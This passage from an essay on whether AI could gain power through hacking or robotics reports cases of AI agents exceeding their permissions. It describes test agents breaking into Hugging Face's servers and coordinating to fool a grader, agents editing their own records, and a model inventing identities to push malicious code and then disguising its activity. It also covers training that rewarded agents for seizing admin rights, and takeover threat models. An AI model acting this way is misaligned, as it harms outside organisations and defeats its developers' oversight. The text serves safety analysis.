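| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 3.7 | 5.5 | 18.3 |

A fixed lag of two years would give an AI little time to turn footholds in computer networks into hard power before the industrial route opened anyway. The lag of nearly 15 years in the bottom right of the table would make the digital route much more important.

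Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions the digital figures by comparing benchmark-based horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. By the same arithmetic, a constant 33-fold gap would put digital skill about 18 months behind the benchmark-based estimates. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

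### Robot skill in late 2026

A robot policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, rated 44 policies using results from 395,092 trials on four simulated benchmarks. The tasks include putting an apple in a drawer, stacking bowls and pouring balls into a vase. On their scale,

odds of success = capability of the policy / difficulty of the task

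Doubling a policy's capability raises its expected score on a task from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%.

Capability has doubled about every 8.5 months on average since the end of 2022. The best policy improved more slowly than that until June 2026, then sped up about tenfold. The growth rates that Yang and colleagues give imply that its capability doubled about every 21 months before June and about every two months since.

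These are doublings in the odds of success, so they can't be compared with METR's doublings in task length. The faster trend is also based on less than half a year of data. But raw scores also jumped. On one benchmark with randomised scenes, the best score stayed at 46% for over a year and then rose to 76% between August and October 2026.

Some of the best results came from general language models with no robot training. GPT-5.5, released in April, ranked 39th of the 44, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, ranked sixth. Anthropic then reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo, the hardest of the four benchmarks, where the best purpose-built policy scored 42%. Yang and colleagues had detailed results for only three of these language models. Those three scored 12 points higher than the scale predicted on open-ended tasks, 7 points lower on tasks that need precision, and 9 points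 lower on long tasks.

If each new general model is better at both code and robot control, physical skill should lag behind digital skill by a more constant amount, instead of falling further behind as Tesla's software did.

Real robots are harder to control. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) let nine general models control a pair of real robot arms. Each model attempted six RoboDojo tasks 20 times, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The best models averaged 45% to 48%, counting partial progress, but seldom finished a whole task.

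Results varied a lot between tasks. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their attempts. The nine models made 180 attempts to stand bottles upright. They stood up one bottle in six of those attempts and never more than one, although the researchers had placed the bottles awkwardly far from the robot. Claude Opus 5.5 once squeezed a pen lid, which shot out of reach.

The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October. A score of 48% can double only once more, so this trend must flatten soon even if the models keep improving.

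The models do better when they have more time. Leet and colleagues describe another experiment in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, including assembling parts and folding a towel. But it took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars, which is far too slow and expensive for most factory work. In a third experiment, researchers stopped after 33 trials because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements and had damaged the robot.

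Slowness is a particular problem for AI when a physical task must be done in time. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tested robot tasks with a time limit. An agent using GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0% when all its thinking time counted against the limit and 46.1% when only one-hundredth of it did. Human operators scored 85.4% in real time. AI may not stay this slow, though, since the best rate of work in Leet and colleagues' experiments rose 4.4-fold in four months.

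Robots also perform worse in unfamiliar surroundings. In Yang and colleagues' data, randomising the scene on one benchmark cut a typical expected score from 50% to 8%. Homes and building sites constantly vary in this way, while a factory can keep everything in its place.

Paid work also requires reliability. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. The car that needs help once an hour has a 50% horizon of 42 minutes, but its chance of needing no help falls below 99% after 36 seconds. Mistakes are often easier to recover from in software, because a coding agent can rerun a failed program, while a robot can't retry a task with a glass it has broken.

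### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

Of all machines, humanoid robots could most easily take over jobs designed for human bodies. Estimates of how many have been shipped differ. The first three counts in the table come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and the last comes from Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

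| Who counted | Where | Shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | world | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | world | more than 22,000 |
| A Chinese robot-industry alliance | Chinese makers only | more than 30,000 |
| A second Chinese industry body | China only | more than 40,000 |

Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports that Unitree, one of the two largest makers, excludes wheeled robots from its total. Counterpoint's figure is nearly four times as high as a year earlier, so production is growing fast on any definition.

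It is less clear how many of these robots do useful work. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) describes leading makers putting them on trial factory lines, while the industry report behind the 40,000 figure claims they are routinely deployed at scale. But a shipment count includes every robot sold, whatever the buyer does with it. Robots sorted smartphones and inspected power equipment in August, but these were demonstrations at a trade show in Beijing. In the United States, The Robot Report has a picture of a Figure robot at a welding station in a BMW plant.

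Even 80,000 robots a year would be a tiny workforce compared with the hundreds of millions of people who work in manufacturing. A developer can copy a skilled model in minutes, but somebody has to build each robot. A sudden improvement in robot skill would therefore take years to produce a large amount of physical labour, unless AI could use existing machines and workers.

### The shortage of robot data

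Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks a lack of data will hold robots back. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he converts the words and images used to train a large vision-language model into time and gets about 100,000 years. For comparison, a person reading 240 words a minute without sleep would need about 35,000 years to read Olmo 3's pretraining data.

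People filled the internet with text and pictures for their own reasons, but hardly anyone recorded how hard their fingers pressed on a cup, so robots have no comparable data to learn from. In Goldberg and Euchner's *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (2026), Goldberg says friction and touch make physical work difficult.

Researchers are trying to fill the gap with simulation, video of people at work, and demonstrations in which a person steers the robot. Simulated robots can practise in huge numbers, but simulations may miss flaws in real machines. Every model in Leet and colleagues' experiments struggled with problems such as sagging arms and misleading camera angles. Video is plentiful and shows where a hand goes, but not how firmly it grips.

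Demonstrations give the right kind of data slowly, because an hour of work yields only an hour of data. Collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 440,000 people working full time for a year. At $10 an hour, their wages would come to about $9 billion, less than half of what OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. The robots would cost extra, but a rich company could probably afford to close much of the gap if it were sure this would work.

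Researchers can also combine sources of data. For each task, *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) used 80 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot and 40 first-person recordings of people doing the same task by hand. The researchers used the recordings to guide the robot's speed at each stage.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots at work. Companies would use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, and those robots would record data to improve the next ones. If 40,000 robots each recorded eight hours a day, they would collect 100,000 years of data in seven and a half years. Much of the data would repeat the same few movements, so the useful total would grow more slowly.

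Claude Fable 5.2's score counts against Goldberg's argument. The model had no robot training but beat policies built for robots, so text and images evidently teach a lot about what to do with objects. The data shortage may now matter mostly for fine handling, where language models are still weak.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

An AI without capable robots might direct people to do physical work instead. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI advice helps people with physical tasks they have never done before.

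Researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

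Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of the rate without it, or raising it to 2.6 times that rate.

The AI group made somewhat more partial progress. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

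Poor manual skill explains only part of the failure. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one task. These are errors of knowledge, which newer models may well avoid. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it let them watch someone do the work.

The trial tested mid-2025 models and human beginners, so it provides little evidence about robots or the models of late 2026. It is also a poor guide to what an AI could do with hired experts, because an experienced technician already has the manual skill that these participants were trying to learn.

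### Work that no benchmark measures

The time a task takes people is a questionable measure for comparing such different skills. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* contrasts digging a canal across Mexico with persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine, and questions whether hours can measure both kinds of difficulty. Even within digital work, METR found that a video's length barely predicted how hard questions about it were for AI. The problem is worse for robots, because tasks people do in a second without thinking, such as picking up a sock, can be very hard for a machine.

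Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that are cheap to run and easy to score. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that its data hardly covers the main skills of either.

Management is a large part of physical competence. Someone who keeps a factory supplied has to decide which supplier to trust, what to do when a part doesn't arrive, and which machine to repair first. They may not know for months whether those decisions were right. No benchmark measures whether an AI could do this work.

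The nearest evidence comes from research work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. If running factories depends on the same kind of judgement as designing useful tests, better robot hands won't be enough to make AI physically competent.

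## Cases in which AI agents broke into real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had not told them to and did not find out for about a week. By the end of September, AISI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all reported that agents under test had targeted real people or organisations.

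The tests described earlier measured how well models attack when told to. In several of these cases, the agents attacked an outsider on their own initiative.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The company started tens of thousands of agents, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and let many of them run for days. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

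METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra investigated the agents' behavior with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

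Most of the agents on the message board had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. Hundreds of them began working together on ways to fool this grader. One agent with a large budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the other agents.

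The agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to find information about how the grader worked. The table shows the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. An AI model sorted the reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
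| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Models had already shown hacking skill in simulations, and these agents used it on a working company's network.

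The attack was also unnecessary. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, because OpenAI had not set up a grader that checked how agents got their flags.

Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Many noted that it was out of scope, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent acknowledged the problem and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, objecting that this would manipulate a real person. The agent that had suggested the email dropped the idea.

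In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did so. About 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which agents had altered their own records. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, and the investigators found only weak and rare signs that agents tried to hide from people.

### The warnings before it

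Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI investigated its own agents only after an alert on July 19, and on July 20 it told Hugging Face that the agents were probably responsible.

There had been signs for two months, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's account includes these:

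- In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent doing this and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that it did not need to stop.
- On July 4, the agents generated so much traffic that an internal server failed. Staff then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it.
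- On July 7, after rebuilding the server and closing the hole, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

The staff treated the July discovery mainly as a security flaw to fix. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. This fits the worry that people will treat early warning signs from AI as ordinary computer problems.

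OpenAI responded more strongly to the break-in itself. It stopped training the research model and its derivatives, and expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour. OpenAI says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The sceptic in the 2020 debate put a 90% chance on AIs doing things comparable to crimes, and expected such acts to make people much more cautious. The Hugging Face attack seems to be such an act. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the response so far looks closer to the moderate increase in caution that the other side predicted.

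### What the agents had learned in training

Jeffrey Ladish attributes such behaviour to training that rewards models for getting past obstacles. This was partly a guess about what happened inside OpenAI, but the company's review now supports it. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems that were off limits.

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular date on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the date. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the date and earned the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent was supposed to recreate some software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and also earned the reward.

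OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams using a tool for this, and it thinks they carried the habit over to situations where nobody had given them the tool. That makes the agents' cooperation easier to explain, but it is still just as relevant to takeover, because the 2020 argument assumed that many copies of one AI could coordinate against their developer. In this case, hundreds of agents, nearly all running on the same model, worked together on something they knew they weren't allowed to do.

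The agents did not wait until they were strong enough to succeed, although the argument said they would. Each had a task to finish within a limited budget, so it had little to gain by waiting. The argument's proponents had conceded that an AI with a short-term goal might misbehave early.

### A six-day investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say they point out every place where it removed anything else important to their conclusions.

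They also disclosed a conflict of interest. A harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by the AI analysts but weren't confident that they would have noticed them.

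They believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors by their AI analysts. The comparison doesn't extend to the attackers, but GPT-5.6 Sol served in both roles, and its judgement as an analyst was much less impressive than the attack.

The attackers' judgement was uneven too. They spent days trying to fool a grader that did not exist. They repeatedly thought they had found patterns in the system resets, but these soon proved false. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

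### AISI's incident

Something similar happened in Britain while OpenAI was still investigating. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents attacked simulated networks between July 25 and July 28. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits, some aimed at real people.

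| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs affected each other, so these figures should not be read as a 21% rate for Mythos 5 and a 3% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, too, used an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

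In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

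On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped the tests within about an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days.

A badly configured prompt was partly to blame. In some runs, it led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going outside the limits. But in other runs, agents went outside the limits even though they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it had not expected models with safety training to need that instruction.

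AISI could not be certain how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real, and said its analysis so far had given mixed results. It also said it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions, so it could not say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere. In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model attempted the attack.

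AISI had meanwhile tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations of the same kind of attack, and it reported in September that Astra attacked without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI says its own tests show that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be true, since AISI tested one kind of attack and OpenAI tested restrictions in general. AISI's result is more worrying for the digital route, because an attacker can reach many computers at once by tampering with widely used software.

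### Cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September the company added a fourth case, which Infosecurity Magazine reports its first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

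According to *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026), Anthropic had told these agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside testing company had connected them to the internet by mistake. They could therefore reach real systems without having to escape from anything. An agent that attacks a real company in these circumstances might simply be following instructions.

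In September, Anthropic concluded that its July explanation was incomplete. It found that the models had seen evidence that the systems were real, but discounted it and carried on recklessly. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt to conceal it. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that these findings contradict the July explanation.

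Other cases look more like honest mistakes. The testing company Irregular invented a target for one of its challenges, and the target's name happened to match a real website. An OpenAI model that had been told it was offline found the site and broke into it through a basic flaw. Irregular paused the tests and, according to OpenAI, reported related incidents involving other companies' models.

Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Four leading developers have now had break-ins, so the problem can't lie only in one company's training methods.

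### When people supplied the aim

The year before, an AI had carried out much of a real attack, but on behalf of people. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. CircleID reports that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work without direct human control. The hackers got around its safeguards partly by having it play a cybersecurity employee.

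Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams and surveillance.

In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and presumably knew what they wanted the stolen information for, so the break-ins could have served a larger plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose the target themselves and got deep into the company's network, but only to get help with the ExploitGym test.

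### Rogue AI or bad tests?

People disagree about how much to blame the models. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to the article, the AI didn't know it was hacking.

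That last claim has not held up, because the agents' reasoning shows that they knew they were acting outside their task. The claim appeared in July, before Wijk and colleagues published their findings. Carreira's remark is easier to defend, since the agents were seeking information and at least one decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

The impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not why they chose one they knew was off limits. ExploitGym's instructions limited them to the specified flaw. These agents were misaligned by the definition used in the takeover debate, because their goals conflicted with what their developer wanted. There is little evidence that they were "rogue" in the sense of having plans of their own that went beyond the task.

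The missing safeguards are a stronger defence. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and agent software that its coding customers get, and the models' tendency to break into off-limits systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its previous level. That is reassuring for customers but less so about takeover, because developers train and test their most capable models before release, often without those safeguards. The Hugging Face attack began at that stage.

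### What the cases say about the order of skills

If AIs learn to hack before they learn to judge their chances of success, we should expect them to make failed attempts that expose them. Something like this happened in July. The agents were able to break into a real company, Hugging Face, but they misunderstood their test, attracted attention, and lost access about two days after they first got in.

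However, these agents were not attempting a takeover. An agent that is only trying to pass a test has much less reason to hide than one that is seeking power and trying to avoid being switched off, so its carelessness is weak evidence about how a power-seeking AI would behave.

There is also little sign that the agents wanted lasting power. Early on July 12, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analyst had picked out as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, and they report no attempt by these agents to prevent it or to copy themselves elsewhere. When the remaining agents lost access to Hugging Face, one decided the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover.

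The agents collected access they had no immediate use for. Two-thirds of those in the table sought credentials or infrastructure more broadly, and some reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to the group. This is small-scale power-seeking as a means of passing a test.

Some of that access also outlasted the agents that gained it. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of an OpenAI server. The next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. The third premise of the objection from code is that hacking gives an AI a lasting foothold. In this case, one group of agents left a foothold that another group used, without any sign that an agent had planned it. But the foothold was inside the developer's own network, and OpenAI began removing it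 within a day of the alert.

All the main cases come from hacking tests, so they are a biased sample. The testers asked for hacking, removed the filters that discourage it, and supplied the tools. Agents doing other work might almost never behave this way, though OpenAI's records from May suggest that this behavior isn't confined to hacking tests. One agent was filling in a spreadsheet, couldn't open the files it needed, and tried to break into an internal server. One of the first agents to leave a message for other agents was looking for a missing protein database.

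The record is also biased because people can only report the cases they find. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four cases, and OpenAI overlooked its agents' messages for weeks, although the agents made no great effort to hide them from humans. A more careful agent would be less likely to appear in these reports, so the record probably makes AI agents look clumsier than they are.

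## What computer attacks have won for states and criminals

Governments and criminals have been breaking into computers for decades, often with great skill. If hacking alone led to lasting power, some of them should have gained it by now. They have stolen a lot of money and information and sometimes caused serious disruption. But there is no known case of hackers taking over a country, or keeping a city's electricity off for more than a few hours.

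### Six attacks

The table compares six well-known attacks. The figures for effort are rough because attackers rarely publish their costs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million.

| Attack | Known effort | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | perhaps 5–10 programmers for six months, plus spying and testing | about 1,000 of Iran's 9,000 centrifuges broken | months |
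| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | at least six months inside the networks | about 225,000 customers without power | up to six hours |
| NotPetya, 2017 | at least ten weeks inside one software company | about $10 billion of damage worldwide | days to months |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | one leaked password and ready-made ransomware | $4.4 million ransom, main US fuel pipeline closed | five days |
| Bybit, 2025 | about two and a half weeks inside a supplier | about $1.5 billion stolen | mostly permanent |
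| BredoLab, 2009–2010 | one main operator and 143 rented servers | about 30 million computers infected in total | a little over a year |

Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, used four zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. It reached the computers that ran Iran's uranium centrifuges and changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while the operators' screens displayed normal readings. Iran replaced the broken machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

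In Ukraine, hackers working for Russian military intelligence took over grid operators' computers and switched off about 30 substations. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. A second attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

The US and British governments blame the same Russian agency for NotPetya. It began as a malicious update to Ukrainian tax software, then spread by itself and scrambled victims' data beyond repair. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 computers in ten days. NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, and Ukraine made no concessions.

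The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline encrypted only its business computers, but the company closed the pipeline as a precaution. The group behind the ransomware soon announced that it was shutting down, and within a month US authorities had recovered about half of the ransom's value.

The US government attributes the theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, to North Korea. The hackers altered the web page where Bybit's staff approved transfers, so the staff unknowingly approved sending them the money. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could still trace more than two-thirds of the stolen money but had frozen less than 4%.

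BredoLab was a botnet, a network of infected computers that an operator controls remotely. Its operator reportedly earned about €100,000 a month by renting out access to criminals. In October 2010, Dutch police seized the servers that controlled the botnet and used it to warn the infected computers' owners. Armenian police arrested the operator the next day.

### What attackers usually gain

Computer attacks often bring in money, and that gain lasts. North Korea has stolen cryptocurrency year after year despite being poor and heavily sanctioned. At May 2026 prices, $1.5 billion in stolen cryptocurrency would be enough to rent separate machines for 100 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 for at least 18 years, though laundering it would use up some of the money.

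Attackers steal information just as often, and a victim can't take it back. In 2015 the US government discovered that intruders, probably Chinese, had copied background-check records on more than 21 million people. Those records could help a spy agency for decades.

Large disruptions are much rarer than attempts to cause them. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports a count from the chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which averages more than one attack a day. Only a few attacks have cut off power to part of a city.

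Lasting control is the rarest gain from computer attacks. BredoLab's operator had more machines than any government agency could use, but he used them to earn a good income and then went to prison. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, is a better example for the objection from code. US agencies reported in 2024 that it had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. It kept that access partly by doing very little there. An AI running copies of itself on stolen GPUs would be much easier to notice.

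These examples are all attacks that somebody discovered. Spies may have kept access to other systems for even longer, so lasting access is probably more common than it looks. Lasting control over people would be much harder to hide.

### Rid: sabotage, spying and subversion

Thomas Rid, a political scientist, set out the best-known sceptical argument in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). Following the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, he held that an act of war must be violent, be meant to force an opponent to do something, and serve a political purpose. Rid found no computer attack that met all three conditions. He classed the famous cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are all much older than computers.

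Rid also argued that code, unlike a bomb, has no force of its own and can hurt people only through a machine that is already dangerous, such as a train or a chemical plant.

An AI seeking power could do without war for quite a while, because theft and spying could get it money and computers. Rid's argument therefore does little to weaken the third premise of the objection from code, that hacking gives an AI a lasting foothold. It is a bigger problem for the fourth premise, that a foothold leads to hard power, because the AI would then need either people willing to act for it or control of dangerous machines.

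### Gartzke: disruption without an army

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that the harm from computer attacks is usually temporary, because victims repair their systems. The attacker benefits only if it gains something lasting before the repairs are done, and between countries that usually takes military force. He concluded that computer attacks mostly help countries that are already strong.

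Threats work badly too. A victim may not believe a vague threat, but an attacker who makes the threat credible by revealing the flaw gives the victim a chance to fix it. A strong victim can also hit back by other means.

The military cases in *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) mostly fit this argument. Russia combined computer attacks with its invasion of Georgia in 2008, and Caracas briefly lost power as US forces entered Venezuela. In both cases the attacker was far stronger, and troops decided the outcome. Ukraine was closer to Russia in strength, and it recovered quickly when Russia attacked its communications and energy systems in 2022.

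An AI with no troops would be in a worse position than any of these attackers, but it might want something it could get without troops. A few hours of confusion at a developer could be long enough to copy a model's weights off the network, and repairing the network afterwards wouldn't recover the copy.

Ransomware is a partial exception to the point about threats, since Colonial paid. But the $4.4 million ransom was small compared with the cost of keeping the pipeline closed. A government told to give up power would have far more reason to refuse, put up with the damage and go after the attacker's computers.

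### Maschmeyer: speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer explained in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) why many computer attacks disappoint the people who order them. Attackers want speed, heavy damage and control over the effects, but getting more of one usually means getting less of the other two.

Attackers working secretly inside somebody else's system need time to learn how it works without alerting the owner. If they hurry, they understand less and are more likely to fail or cause effects they didn't want. Doing more damage usually means interfering with more machines, which raises the chance of discovery or an accident.

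Stuxnet's makers worked slowly and did precise but limited damage. NotPetya did enormous damage, and its makers lost control of where it spread. In the second attack on Ukraine's grid, a tool meant to disable protective equipment failed because of a programming mistake.

AI should ease this trade-off. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's hardest simulated network, including time spent learning how the network worked. An AI might also catch a programming mistake that a hurried human team would miss.

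But faster thinking wouldn't remove part of the delay. An attacker may have to wait for an administrator to log in, or for a factory to complete a production cycle, before knowing how the system behaves. Control may even get worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were quick and numerous, but misunderstood the test they were trying to pass.

Running many attacks at once also raises the risk that one of them exposes the whole campaign. If each intrusion has a 1% chance of doing so, 100 intrusions have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An AI could reduce this risk by using different tools and servers for each attack, but it would lose some of the efficiency of working at scale.

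### What cheap skilled labour would change

Bahrami and colleagues think that computer attacks have achieved little in war because people had to carry them out, and a team can study only so many targets, write so many exploits and run so many operations at once. AI could do all of this faster and replace tools as defenders block them. Four of the five authors have a commercial interest in the subject because they work for Cisco or Dreadnode, companies that sell AI security products or build AI hacking agents, but their argument still deserves an answer.

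Their most interesting idea is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Even if victims can repair every attack, they may never catch up when new attacks arrive fast enough. Suppose a system takes R hours to repair and then works for W hours before the next successful attack. Then

share of time out of service = R / (W + R)

With a six-hour repair, like the longest outages in Ukraine in 2015, the results are:

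| Time until the next successful attack | Share of time out of service |
|---|---|
| one year | 0.07% |
| one day | 20% |
| six hours | 50% |

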